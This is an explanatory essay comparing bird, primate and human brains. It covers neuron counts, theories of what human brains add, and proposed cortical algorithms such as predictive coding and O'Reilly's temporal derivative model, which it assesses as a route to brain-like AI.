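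The recordings best support the idea that birds and primates go through similar steps. Both seem to gather evidence until they have enough, and to hold items in a memory where neighbouring items interfere with one another. The recordings provide much less evidence about how the tissue learned to take those steps, which is what Byrnes's claim is about.

### Interfering with the neurons

Researchers could rule out some of these explanations by changing the activity of neurons and observing the effects. In birds, most of the evidence so far comes from permanent brain damage. *Stimulus-Response-Outcome Coding in the Pigeon Nidopallium Caudolaterale* reports that pigeons with damage to the NCL have trouble with working memory and with reversal learning, in which the rewarded and unrewarded choices are swapped, but can still tell stimuli apart and move normally.

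The memory problems support the idea that the NCL performs some of the same functions as the prefrontal cortex. The intact discrimination raises a doubt about the moving-dot result, because if a bird can judge stimuli without its NCL, the decision about the dots may take place elsewhere in the brain. This doubt isn't strong, since telling apart two clear stimuli may not require adding up evidence, and other areas may take over after permanent damage.

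Briefly silencing the NCL in the middle of a trial would be a better test. If the NCL holds the running total, silencing it should erase some of the evidence, and the crow should take longer or make more mistakes. If another area holds the total and the NCL only receives a copy, the crow should choose as usual, and the NCL's activity should return to the level it would have reached without the silencing. Silencing LIP or the prefrontal cortex in monkeys in the same way would show whether these areas play the same role as the NCL, which similar recordings can't establish.

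Experimenters could also add false evidence by stimulating cells that prefer one direction of motion. In the invented example, suppose the stimulation has the same effect as another 3% of the dots moving together. The model predicts that stimulation favouring the correct side doubles the drift and raises the accuracy of the animal with the low bound from 59% to 67%. If the stimulation favours the wrong side, it cancels the drift, and accuracy falls to 50%. Stimulating the cells that hold the total should act more like a head start and matter less when the motion is strong.

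Varying the timing of false evidence would also help to distinguish algorithms. A brief pulse early in the trial should keep its effect if the brain adds up all the evidence it receives, but should matter less than a late pulse if the total leaks away. If crows and monkeys gave the same answers on ordinary trials but responded differently to these pulses, that would be good evidence that they had been using different procedures.

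To test Byrnes's claim, researchers would have to interfere with learning. Dopamine, a chemical that carries information about reward, reaches both the NCL and the prefrontal cortex. Experimenters could block it in one of these areas while an animal learns a new rule, or release it at the wrong moment, and record how the neurons' responses change from trial to trial. A proposed learning rule would have to predict those changes in both crows and monkeys, with only a few settings adjusted between the two animals.

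## What human brains add to what they share with other animals

If crows, rats and humans all run the same computation, something else must explain why only humans write proofs. Candidates include more neurons, new kinds of cell, different guidance from the parts of the brain outside the cortex, and knowledge that people pass on to one another. A programmer could supply some of these fairly easily, but if one of the others is the explanation, an algorithm copied from mice or crows would lack the most important part.

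### How researchers count neurons

The simplest candidate for what human brains add is more cells. Researchers used to estimate the number of cells by stereology, counting those in small samples of thin slices and scaling up to the whole brain. In 2005, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a faster method, the isotropic fractionator, which turns brain tissue into a liquid.

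*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers count the neurons in a brain. They cut the brain into blocks and grind each one in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei floating in the liquid. Each cell normally has one nucleus, so they can count cells by counting nuclei. They add a dye that makes the nuclei glow, shake the liquid to spread them evenly, and count those in a tiny measured volume under a microscope. Finally, they find what share of the cells are neurons by using an antibody that marks NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons.

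Suppose a block yields 20 millilitres of liquid, and a sample of 0.0001 millilitres contains 150 nuclei. The block then had 30 million cells. If the antibody marks a tenth of the nuclei, 3 million of those cells were neurons.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 0.4 kg | 28 billion | 7.4 billion |
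| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Kea (a parrot) | under 25 g | – | 1.28 billion |
| Raven | under 25 g | – | 1.2 billion |

*The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the human counts, and *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives the chimpanzee's total. Güntürkün and colleagues give the pallial counts for the chimpanzee and the birds. Rodents have far fewer neurons. In *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the biologist Madeline Lancaster notes that an octopus has about 500 million neurons, almost ten times as many as a mouse. By these counts, a human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's.

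The famous figure of 86 billion is less certain than it looks. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men. With so small a sample, the true average for men could lie anywhere in the range

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains, and t is a factor that allows for the size of the sample. Here this gives 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4 billion, or roughly 73 to 99 billion. Another team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of only 67 billion. Goriely considers differences in age, sex, brain weight and laboratory technique, and finds none of them a satisfactory explanation.

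Estimates for the human cortex vary even more. Three studies gave averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individual brains ranged from about 7 to 32 billion. Part of this spread is probably measurement error, but it is still a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a twofold difference between species.

### The scaled-up-brain hypothesis

Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. In most groups of mammals, brains with more neurons also have larger neurons on average, so brain mass grows much faster than the number of neurons. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, mass rises with the number of neurons to the power 1.29 in non-primate mammals, but only to the power 1.13 in primates. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore makes a primate brain about 13 times heavier and another mammal's brain about 20 times heavier, so a large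 primate brain can hold many more neurons than another mammal's brain of the same mass.

*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has about the mass these rules predict for a primate with its number of neurons. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to those in the cerebellum is also typical. Humans simply have more neurons than any other primate, possibly because their ancestors overcame a limit on how many neurons their energy supply could support.

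Beyond anatomy, Herculano-Houzel makes the bolder claim that the absolute number of neurons largely explains what an animal can do. If so, humans could write proofs with enough copies of the algorithm they share with other primates, without a new one.

Elephants should be a good test of whether brain size explains human abilities, because their brains are about three times as heavy as ours. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the neurons of one adult male. The elephant had three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. Its cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but only a third as many neurons. The researchers took this to support the idea that cortical neurons underlie human abilities.

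However, the researchers used the elephant result to shape the hypothesis as well as to test it, since they restricted the claim to the cortex only after seeing that result. Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that abilities depend on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. Elephants have about 256 billion of these neurons and humans about 85 billion, so elephants should be far ahead. The restriction is reasonable, because the elephant's huge cerebellum may mainly serve its trunk and its very low-pitched calls.

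Whales provided a fairer test of whether the number of cortical neurons determines cognitive ability. Researchers using stereology had estimated that a minke whale has 12.8 billion of these neurons and a long-finned pilot whale more than 37 billion. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* concludes that pilot whales should be cognitively superior to humans if the number of neurons determines ability. Herculano-Houzel's group replied that the estimates must be wrong. They predicted that even a pilot whale would have only about 3 billion, based on counts in cattle-like mammals, which are close relatives of whales.

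Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues then counted the cortical neurons in the right half of one minke whale's brain, using 148 blocks of tissue, and doubled the result. The total was 3.2 billion, which matches the scaling rules for the whale's relatives. They think the earlier studies sampled too little tissue. The earlier estimate would require more than 11,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter, but they found about 2,400.

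This largely removes the minke whale as a counterexample, although the pilot whale's neuron count was extrapolated rather than measured. It does little to confirm that neuron number explains ability, because researchers would also need to know how well whales reason, and nobody can give a minke whale the tests that chimpanzees and ravens take.

### Why ravens keep up with chimpanzees

Small-brained birds only partly fit the hypothesis. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) gives ranges of 136 million to 2.17 billion neurons for songbirds and 227 million to 3.14 billion for parrots. Lewis describes these as counts for the pallium, but they are probably totals for the whole brain,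 because a raven, the largest songbird, has only 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium.

A bird can be clever with a brain the size of a walnut because its neurons are densely packed. A rook's brain weighs the same as a marmoset's but has three times as many pallial neurons. Among 111 bird species, the number of pallial neurons was the best predictor of complex cognition.

The number of pallial neurons seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between human and chimpanzee abilities. A chimpanzee has six times as many of these neurons as a raven, yet the two perform about equally on most tests. A human has only about twice as many as a chimpanzee and does things that no chimpanzee does. But the tests may be too coarse to reveal what the chimpanzee gains from its extra neurons, or a bird's neuron and a mammal's may not contribute equally.

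Güntürkün and colleagues offer another answer, that associative neurons matter more than others. These neurons lie between the senses and the motor areas, and they compare them to the hidden layers of an artificial network. A crow has twice as many associative neurons as an ostrich, although the ostrich's brain is 2.5 times as large. A crow also has about as many as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex, though they admit this comparison is not quite fair, because a chimpanzee has associative neurons elsewhere too.

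Large numbers of associative neurons are one of the four hard-to-replace features that clever birds and mammals share. Crocodiles have two of the others, an NCL (though a tiny one) and plenty of dopamine in it, but these are evidently not enough by themselves to make an animal clever. Pigeons also have an NCL, but they learn abstract rules much more slowly than crows.

Birds can sustain so many neurons partly because each one uses little energy. A pigeon's neurons use about a third as much as a mammal's. Birds are also warmer, at 40 to 42°C, and heat makes signals travel faster along nerve fibres. This may be one reason crows judged the moving dots so quickly, and it would be unrelated to the algorithm.

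Mammals and birds may store memories by different procedures. In mammals, the hippocampus and cortex exchange signals during sleep, which helps turn recent experiences into lasting memories. Birds lack the main brain rhythms involved and have no direct connection between the hippocampus and the NCL. Yet food-storing birds remember where they hid their food better than almost any other animal. An algorithm probably wouldn't have to copy the mammalian procedure to form lasting memories.

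Güntürkün and colleagues set out to explain why ravens can match chimpanzees cognitively. Humans and chimpanzees share all four features, so the researchers' account leaves the gap between humans and other apes largely unexplained, unless that gap comes from humans having many more associative neurons.

### New kinds of cell or more of the old ones

If human brains run a new computation, their cells or connections should show some sign of it. Many of the reported differences come from comparing people with mice, and most of these are features of primates in general. The table, based on Lancaster's review, separates the comparison with mice from the comparison with other primates.

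| Feature of the human cortex | Compared with a mouse | Compared with other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | In the primary visual cortex, grey matter 2.5 times as thick and upper layers more than 4 times as thick | Same arrangement of layers |
| Types of neuron | Extra types in layer 4 | No type confirmed as unique to humans |
| Activity of the gene FOXP2 | In layers 3 to 6, not just layer 6 | Much the same |
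| Dendrites, the branches that receive signals | More branching and larger spines | Longer and more branched than a chimpanzee's, with 4 times as many spines per neuron |
| Number of cortical neurons | Far greater | About twice as many as other great apes |

The first three rows might include new computations, but none unique to humans. Primates have a dorsolateral region of prefrontal cortex that rodents lack, and their prefrontal cortex has a layer 4 of small cells. Byrnes would count an extra layer as a change of settings. Even so, researchers who study planning in mice may be studying a circuit that differs from ours in the region that matters for planning.

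The gene FOXP2 can be necessary for speech without being the reason humans talk and other primates don't. Geneticists discovered its importance in a large family with a speech and language disorder, which made it an attractive candidate for what makes humans special. But other primates have much the same pattern of FOXP2 activity in their neurons.

The evidence for human-only cell types is also weak. Researchers once thought that von Economo neurons might be unique to humans, then found them in other mammals. The rosehip neuron, an inhibitory type discovered more recently in human cortex, is still a candidate because researchers had compared it only with mouse cells when Lancaster wrote. Inhibitory cells can change what a circuit computes, so a type found only in humans could matter a good deal, but researchers would first have to show that chimpanzees lack it.

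The last two rows mostly look like changes of settings. Twice as many neurons, each with four times as many spines, give about eight times as many connections of this kind. Lancaster estimates the gain at roughly 14 trillion connections. An engineer could make a similar change to a network by adding units and giving each unit more inputs.

Different branches of a neuron's dendrites can process their inputs partly separately, which is one reason a deep network needs several layers to imitate a single neuron. If the longer dendrites of human neurons have more such branches, each neuron may carry out a more complicated calculation than a chimpanzee's does. A program could probably compensate by using a larger number of simple units, though this would take more computing power.

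The way the extra neurons form also suggests a change of settings. A human fetus produces its cortical neurons in about 112 days, so to make 8 billion extra neurons it must produce almost 3 million more every hour. Lancaster thinks this is probably because humans have more of the cells that produce neurons, and those cells divide for longer. Genetic changes that lengthen this period could greatly enlarge the cortex without changing the rules by which its neurons connect or learn.

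Lancaster infers that human evolution added more columns to the cortex without redesigning them, since cell types occur in the same proportions across great apes. This agrees with Byrnes's view that humans have a great many columns of a common kind. But columns differ more across distantly related mammals. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 10,800 neurons under each square millimetre of the elephant's cortex, compared with 80,000 in humans and 123,000 in squirrel monkeys.

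This evidence doesn't rule out a computation unique to humans. The wiring and the rules for changing connections could both differ in ways that counts of cells and spines would miss. But decades of research have produced far more evidence that humans have more of what apes have than that they have anything new.

### Steering what the brain learns

Two animals with the same learning procedure will learn different skills if they find different things rewarding. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, last revised January 2026) gives this as the main explanation of why human and squirrel cortexes learn different things.

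Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem contains the parts that Byrnes thinks learn from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, fairly directly. This subsystem can act by itself, and it also sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. A squirrel's brainstem might send a reward for burying nuts, and a person's for gaining status, though Byrnes calls this an oversimplification.

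The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing because genes can't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent a hawk or a face. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, does some of this processing. It can detect simple cues, such as a dark shape growing larger overhead, before the cortex has learned anything about birds.

People feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, but no hardwired circuit could contain the concept of a colleague. Byrnes's proposed explanation, described in an essay in Asterisk, is that the brain has a large set of circuits called Thought Assessors, probably mostly in the striatum. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, using whatever the cortex is representing at the time.

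Laughter is Byrnes's best-developed example. Byrnes thinks a baby laughs when tickled because circuits in the hypothalamus respond to slight signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come before laughter. As the child's concepts become more abstract, the same assessor can respond to a joke, which involves no physical danger.

Some evidence fits this picture. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if genes specify those regions in detail while the cortex learns. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different part of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. This suggests that even a small brain can train many separate predictors. But neither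 finding shows that Thought Assessors exist, and by the essay's own account, nobody has fully worked out the theory in biological or algorithmic terms.

### What a copied cortex would lack

A perfect copy of the cortex connected to a camera and a microphone would learn to predict the incoming images and sounds. But nothing would make one prediction more worthwhile than another, and the copy would have no reason to act.

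One remedy is an innate curiosity drive, which rewards the program for finding things it can't yet predict. AI researchers used this idea to build programs that succeed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which ordinary trial and error rarely earns any points. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would need such a drive, at least at first. A more experienced program could look for information because it had learned that doing so is useful.

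Curiosity alone doesn't direct a learner to any particular subject, though. Byrnes imagines a curious program that forever finds patterns in the shapes of clouds and never studies people or technology. Human babies seem to avoid this because their brainstems draw their attention to faces and speech. A program may need a similar push towards the parts of the world it could learn most from.

Such a push could be quite simple. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a model in which an infant starts with a detector for one object making another move. The object causing the movement is probably a hand, so the infant can learn what hands look like from the examples it detects. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so an infant that can also detect faces can then learn to tell where someone is looking. That helps the infant attend to the same things as its parents, and imitate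 them.

The copy would also need substitutes for several structures that work with the cortex:

- The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, learn from reward which actions to favour, and form a loop with the cortex through the thalamus. Songbirds have a similar loop, which they use to learn their songs.
- The thalamus is, in Byrnes's view, largely part of the cortex's own algorithm, so a programmer would probably have to copy the two together.
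- The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. It exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex as well as with areas that control movement, so it may contribute to thought.

Other mammals have all of these structures, and most have about the same ratio as humans, roughly four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex. The structures are therefore unlikely to explain what makes humans different, even if a working copy needs them.

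Byrnes also points to the telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum. It makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 77% in certain parrots, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. Byrnes concludes that flexible intelligence needs a very large learning subsystem. The share rises clearly from frogs to apes, but it is only slightly higher in humans than in chimpanzees and those parrots, so it also leaves most of the human difference unexplained.

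A change in steering might explain more. If human ancestors became more interested in speech, in imitating others or in finding out why things happen, the same cortex would have learned very different things. The genetic change could have been small. This is hard to test because nobody yet has a good map of the steering circuits. The Asterisk essay suggests comparing them in related species with different social instincts, which would be a sensible place to start.

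### Language, long childhoods and accumulated knowledge

People had brains as large as ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote a proof, so the brain alone can't explain proofs, even if human brain cells are special. People also needed number systems, writing and the idea of a proof, all of which they learn from others.

Other animals learn from one another too. Sulphur-crested cockatoos worked out how to open household rubbish bins, and the habit spread by social learning to 44 suburbs of Sydney, with local differences in technique. Wild apes teach their young to use tools. But one clever cockatoo could discover how to open a bin by itself, while humans also learn from one another things that nobody could invent alone in a lifetime, such as modern mathematics.

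A simple invented model shows how much teaching could matter. Suppose each generation discovers d useful ideas and passes on a fraction p of everything it knows. The total, K, stops growing when the ideas lost equal the ideas gained:

K = pK + d, which gives K = d/(1 − p)

| Fraction passed on (p) | New ideas per generation (d) | Ideas eventually known (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 50 |
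| 0.99 | 5 | 500 |

Learners in all three rows discover things equally well, but the population in the last row ends up with fifty times as many ideas as the one in the first, only because it loses fewer of them. A modest improvement in teaching or attention could therefore lead similar learners to think very differently.

The model also shows why a long childhood could help. If learning each idea from someone else takes a month, a child can learn 10 ideas in less than a year and 50 in about four years, but learning all 500 would take almost 42 years. A species can accumulate more ideas by giving its young more time to learn, by teaching faster, or by having individuals specialise in different things, and humans do all three.

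Language makes teaching faster and more exact. A demonstration can show how to crack a nut, but it can't easily convey what happened yesterday or why a method failed. According to Lancaster, trained apes can form phrases of several words but can't embed one statement inside another, as in "Ann thinks that the bridge will fall". A proof depends on embedding because it has to state what would follow if something else were true.

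The same apes show that culture can't be the whole explanation. They had human teachers and a ready-made system of symbols, and some of them learned many signs, but they did not come to think like humans. Human children must have something the apes lack, perhaps a larger cortex, a stronger interest in speech, or a special ability with grammar. Lancaster also notes that no other animal has shown a child's constant urge to ask questions. That sounds more like a difference in steering than in the cortical algorithm, and a child who asks questions would raise the value of p.

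Humans may have a special circuit for grammar, but the evidence for one is weak. Other primates have counterparts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the main language regions of the human cortex, and seem to use them for communication. Chatbots use general-purpose networks with no built-in rules of grammar, yet they learn to produce sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. However, they train on far more language than any child hears, so the human brain might still have an innate advantage that lets it learn from less.

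### What a programmer would have to add

The algorithm would be easiest to copy if human brains differed from those of other animals mainly in having more neurons. Someone who had worked out the algorithm in a mouse or a crow could then run a larger version of it. Longer dendrites and extra connections would complicate this only slightly, unless human neurons also follow different learning rules.

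Accumulated knowledge would also be fairly easy to supply, because people have already written much of it down and a program wouldn't have to rediscover it. The program would still need enough interest in language to learn from it, and some skills may require practice or conversation with people.

The difficulty of copying the steering subsystem depends on how much of it intelligence requires. Byrnes thinks a few parts of it might be enough, including curiosity and a tendency to attend to people, language and technology. As evidence that many social instincts are optional, Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of them and still understand the world well. This is good evidence that an adult can be intelligent without guilt or sympathy, but weaker evidence about what a child needs, since these people presumably paid attention to faces and speech when they were young.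 If normal development depends on hundreds of finely tuned signals, a programmer would have to decipher the messiest part of the brain or find replacements by trial and error.

A computation unique to humans would be the hardest to copy, because researchers couldn't find it in crows or mice and can't cut, silence or rewire healthy human brains to study it. Lancaster hopes to learn more from organoids, small pieces of human or ape brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells and can alter genetically. Organoids can show how a human gene changes the growth of neurons and their connections. They would be much less useful for finding a computation that occurs only when a whole brain learns a language.

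## Attempts to write down the cortical algorithm and run it

Several researchers have described algorithms for the cortex precisely enough to run them on a computer, but nobody has shown that the cortex uses any of them. Granier and colleagues, who think the cortex's repeated wiring suggests a single algorithm, still called it "as yet unknown" in November 2026. Other groups simulate brain tissue in detail, which doesn't require first understanding what it computes.

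### Predictive coding step by step

The best-known proposal is predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard turned into a model of the visual cortex in 1999. Each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and the lower level sends up the error in that prediction. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (Stenlund, 2025) gives the rules in a form programmers can use.

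The smallest possible network has one input, u, and one estimate, x, of what caused it. A connection of strength w turns the estimate into a prediction, wx, so the error is e = u − wx. The network improves its estimate by repeating

x ← x + η × w × e

where η, the rate, sets the size of each step. Suppose w is 2, the input is 4, the first estimate is 1 and the rate is 0.1.

| Step | Estimate (x) | Prediction (wx) | Error (e) | Change in estimate |
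|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 3.28 | 0.72 | 0.144 |

Each error is 60% of the one before, so the estimate approaches 2 and the error shrinks towards zero.

In a larger network, a higher level also predicts what x should be. The rule then becomes

x ← x + η × (w × e − e′)

where e′ is the difference between x and the higher level's prediction. If the higher level predicts 1, the estimate settles at 1.8, a compromise between the input and the expectation. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) adds that the network should give less weight to noisier errors. If fog made the error from the eyes count only half as much, the estimate would settle at about 1.67, closer to the expectation.

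Once the estimate has settled, the network learns by changing the connection:

w ← w + η × e × x

In the example without fog, the remaining error is 0.4, so w rises from 2 to 2.072. If the same input and expectation occur again, the error will settle at about 0.36. The network adjusts its estimates quickly to interpret the current input, and its connections slowly to improve later predictions.

The learning rule appeals to neuroscientists because a connection needs only the error at one end and the activity at the other, as *Relaxing the Constraints on Predictive Coding Models* (2020) points out. The rule for estimates is harder to fit to biology. It multiplies the error by w, so the fibre that carries errors up would need the same strength as the one that carries predictions down. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* notes that modellers can relax this requirement.

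Predictive coding can also train networks with many layers. Stenlund cites work by James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showing that it can use only local changes to approximate backpropagation, the method that trains most modern AI. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) gives the mathematics for a simple case in which the trainer holds the input and the correct output fixed. Each layer settles at the activity it would have in an ordinary network, plus a correction that depends on the output error.

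### Evidence for predictions in the cortex

An influential 2012 proposal assigns these roles to layers of the cortex. Pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 would send errors up, those in layers 5 and 6 would send predictions down, and layer 4 would help compare the two (Das, Ray and Bhattacharya, 2026, *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain*). Inhibitory cells would adjust how much each error counts.

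Das and colleagues list three findings in its favour. The brain responds less to a repeated stimulus, responds more to one that breaks a pattern, and sometimes responds to silence when it expected a sound. The response to silence is the best evidence, because neuron fatigue could explain a weaker response to repetition but not a response to a missing sound. Granier and colleagues describe single-cell evidence that one type of Sst cell, a class of inhibitory neuron, carries a strong error-correction signal in part of the mouse cortex.

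The anatomy fits predictive coding less neatly. In monkeys, upper and lower layers both send signals up and down the hierarchy. The mouse cortex isn't very hierarchical. One study that Granier and colleagues cite scores it at 19%, where 0% is random and 100% is a perfect hierarchy. These findings count against the simplest version of predictive coding, but they don't rule out the theory as a whole, because areas could exchange predictions without forming a strict hierarchy.

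Most researchers on both sides accept that the cortex makes predictions. They disagree about whether some of its neurons subtract the prediction from the input and send on the result. Granier and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how local circuits calculate this difference, or even whether they do so explicitly. Das and colleagues match the cortex's layers to a different algorithm of their own, so the layers can fit more than one theory.

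### Errors as changes over time

Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the Astera Institute and the University of California, Davis, thinks the cortex learns from prediction errors without any neurons that represent them. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), he calls this the temporal derivative model because the error is a change in the same neurons' activity over time.

Suppose a network has a sensory layer, a hidden layer and a prediction layer, and the hidden and prediction layers excite each other. The sensory input arrives first, and the network settles on a prediction. About a tenth of a second later, the actual outcome drives the prediction layer. If the outcome raises a prediction neuron's activity from 0.4 to 0.6, the error is 0.2. If that neuron excites a hidden neuron through a connection of strength 0.5, the hidden neuron's input rises by 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1.

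Backpropagation would send the hidden neuron the same number, because it also multiplies the error by the strength of the connection. In the brain, the match would be only approximate and would require the connections in the two directions to have similar strengths. But the network would not need separate machinery for sending errors backwards, because its ordinary feedback would carry them.

O'Reilly thinks the thalamus provides the two phases. Its pulvinar region receives many weak inputs from layer 6 of higher areas, which together produce a prediction. It also receives a few very strong inputs from layer 5 of lower areas, which fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and make it represent the actual outcome. The pulvinar sends the prediction and then the outcome back to the cortex.

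Each synapse must then detect whether activity rose or fell. O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes with opposite effects compete there, one tracking recent activity and the other activity over a longer period. In a simplified version, the synapse compares the firing rate over the last 100 milliseconds with the average over the last 200, and strengthens if the recent rate is higher.

| Firing rate in the two halves | Recent rate minus average | Predicted change | Observed change |
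|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 per second | 50 − 37.5 = 12.5 | Strengthens | Strengthened |
| 50, then 25 per second | 25 − 37.5 = −12.5 | Weakens | Weakened |
| 25 throughout | 0 | None | None |
| 50 throughout | 0 | None | None |

The last column comes from a 2026 experiment in which Jang, Flores, Zito and O'Reilly made connected pairs of neurons fire in these patterns ten times in a laboratory preparation. The most informative result is in the last row, where the neurons fired fastest throughout but their connection did not change. Under Hebbian learning, in which neurons that fire together strengthen their connection, this pair's connection should have strengthened the most.

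### The case for the rival algorithms

O'Reilly argues that an account of the cortex must satisfy all three of Marr's levels, and that only this model does. At the computational level, backpropagation is the only learning method that has produced modern language models. O'Reilly thinks Hebbian learning fails at this level because it picks up local patterns but has no good way to train many layers together. O'Reilly also thinks predictive coding fails at the lower levels because it needs separate neurons and pathways for predictions, outcomes and errors, and the cortex shows no such separation. Sending only errors upwards would also conflict with evidence that higher areas represent what an animal is seeing.

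Defenders of predictive coding have a good reply to the last objection. In Stenlund's network, every level contains estimates as well as errors, so a higher area can represent a face even if the messages it receives from below are errors. The error-correcting Sst cells are also the kind of specialised neuron that O'Reilly's model doesn't use. Predictive coding, like O'Reilly's model, can approximate backpropagation, so the success of language models isn't evidence for one over the other.

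The success of language models shows that backpropagation works on computer chips with huge amounts of data. A child learns from much less, so that success may not show that the cortex uses backpropagation. O'Reilly reports that the model learns a wide range of tasks in Axon, a program that simulates spiking neurons, but doesn't compare its performance with that of language models, even though the argument relies on their success.

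The synapse experiment is better support, because the model predicted an unusual result. But it tested only four firing patterns, and other rules that respond to rising activity could explain the results. The proposed role of the thalamus is also open to dispute. Murray Sherman and Martin Usrey suggest that its strong inputs from layer 5 carry copies of commands for movement, and Granier and colleagues say no coherent picture of these connections has emerged.

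O'Reilly's model doesn't reduce cortical learning to a single rule either. He accepts that the output cells of layer 5 may also learn in a faster way that links events several seconds apart. A programmer might have to copy both rules and work out how they interact.

In birds, the sensory part of the DVR has no direct output to the thalamus, so it could not run O'Reilly's loop as described. A bird might still learn from changes over time if the outcome reached its neurons by another route, such as through the arcopallium. Birds and mammals would then share the rule for changing connections but not the circuit that supplies the outcome.

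### Algorithms built from cell types

Granier and colleagues start from the wiring rather than a favoured algorithm. A modeller first defines a few types of neuron and a few types of connection, including how each connection learns. A table called a blueprint then lists which neuron types connect to which, and how. The model might use one blueprint within each area, another for signals going up the hierarchy and a third for signals coming down. Another table lists which blueprint links each pair of areas.

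This makes the description much shorter. Suppose a model has 10 areas, each with 10 types of neuron and 100 neurons of each type. Recording whether each of its 10,000 neurons connects to each of the others takes 100 million bits. With four blueprints and four types of connection, the tables take only about 1,000 bits. (Granier and colleagues report higher totals for this example, but their formulas give the figures used here.) Such a saving would help explain how a small genome could specify a large cortex.

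One demonstration used tables for a network with two types of pyramidal cell, one carrying signals up and the other carrying errors down. The network ran a version of backpropagation. The wiring was then removed from the tables, and a program searched for it by making random changes and keeping whichever circuit learned best to classify points in a yin-yang pattern from their coordinates. The search found the backpropagation circuit again, and a larger network with that circuit reached 96% accuracy, as good as an ordinary network.

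The researchers made the search easier by first choosing neurons and learning rules that suited backpropagation, so the program only had to connect them. The model also had no inhibitory cells, and some of its neurons had negative firing rates, which real neurons can't have. Granier and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that the same framework could describe predictive coding. The framework is useful because it gives researchers a common language for comparing algorithms with anatomical data. Researchers could also use it to write tables for a bird's cell types.

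Wiring between areas can affect behaviour even if the learning rule stays the same. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* (Tugsbayar et al., 2026) compared networks that differed only in their feedback connections on a task that combined sight and sound. The network with feedback modelled on the human brain relied more on sight in a flexible way, as people do. eLife's editors judged the benefits for learning to be modest. In Byrnes's terms, the difference in behaviour is evidence that a programmer would need some of the cortex's settings as well as its algorithm to reproduce human behaviour.

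### Hawkins's columns in software

Jeff Hawkins, whose first book brought Mountcastle's idea to many programmers, later proposed that each cortical column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with where it is sensing. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of his company Numenta, implements this idea in open-source software called Monty. Monty contains repeated learning modules that stand in for columns, each receiving input from a small patch of a sensor.

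Suppose a module has learned the shapes of a mug, a bowl and a can. It detects a curved rim, which could belong to any of them. It moves its sensor down and to the side and finds a handle, which leaves only the mug. Other modules, sensing other parts of the object, vote on what it is and which way it is facing, so together they may recognise it without moving. Each module stores an object as a set of features at particular positions, so it can learn a new object from a few views without retraining on the old ones.

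Monty is probably the most literal attempt to program a cortex made of identical columns. Instead of simulating neurons, it uses ordinary code to keep track of positions in space. Byrnes would accept that shortcut because the code does the same useful job that the tissue is supposed to do. But if Monty works well, that shows only that columns could recognise objects this way. Its published tests have mainly covered recognising objects and their orientation, which is far from the planning and language that an account of general intelligence has to explain.

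### Detailed models of rodent cortex

Some researchers hope that reproducing enough of the tissue will also reproduce the computation. In 2015, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated about 31,000 neurons from the touch cortex of a young rat. Nobody had a map of the real connections, so the researchers estimated them from the shapes of cells and measurements in small samples. The model reproduced several patterns of activity found in living tissue, such as a shift between synchronised and irregular firing, but it did not learn to do anything.

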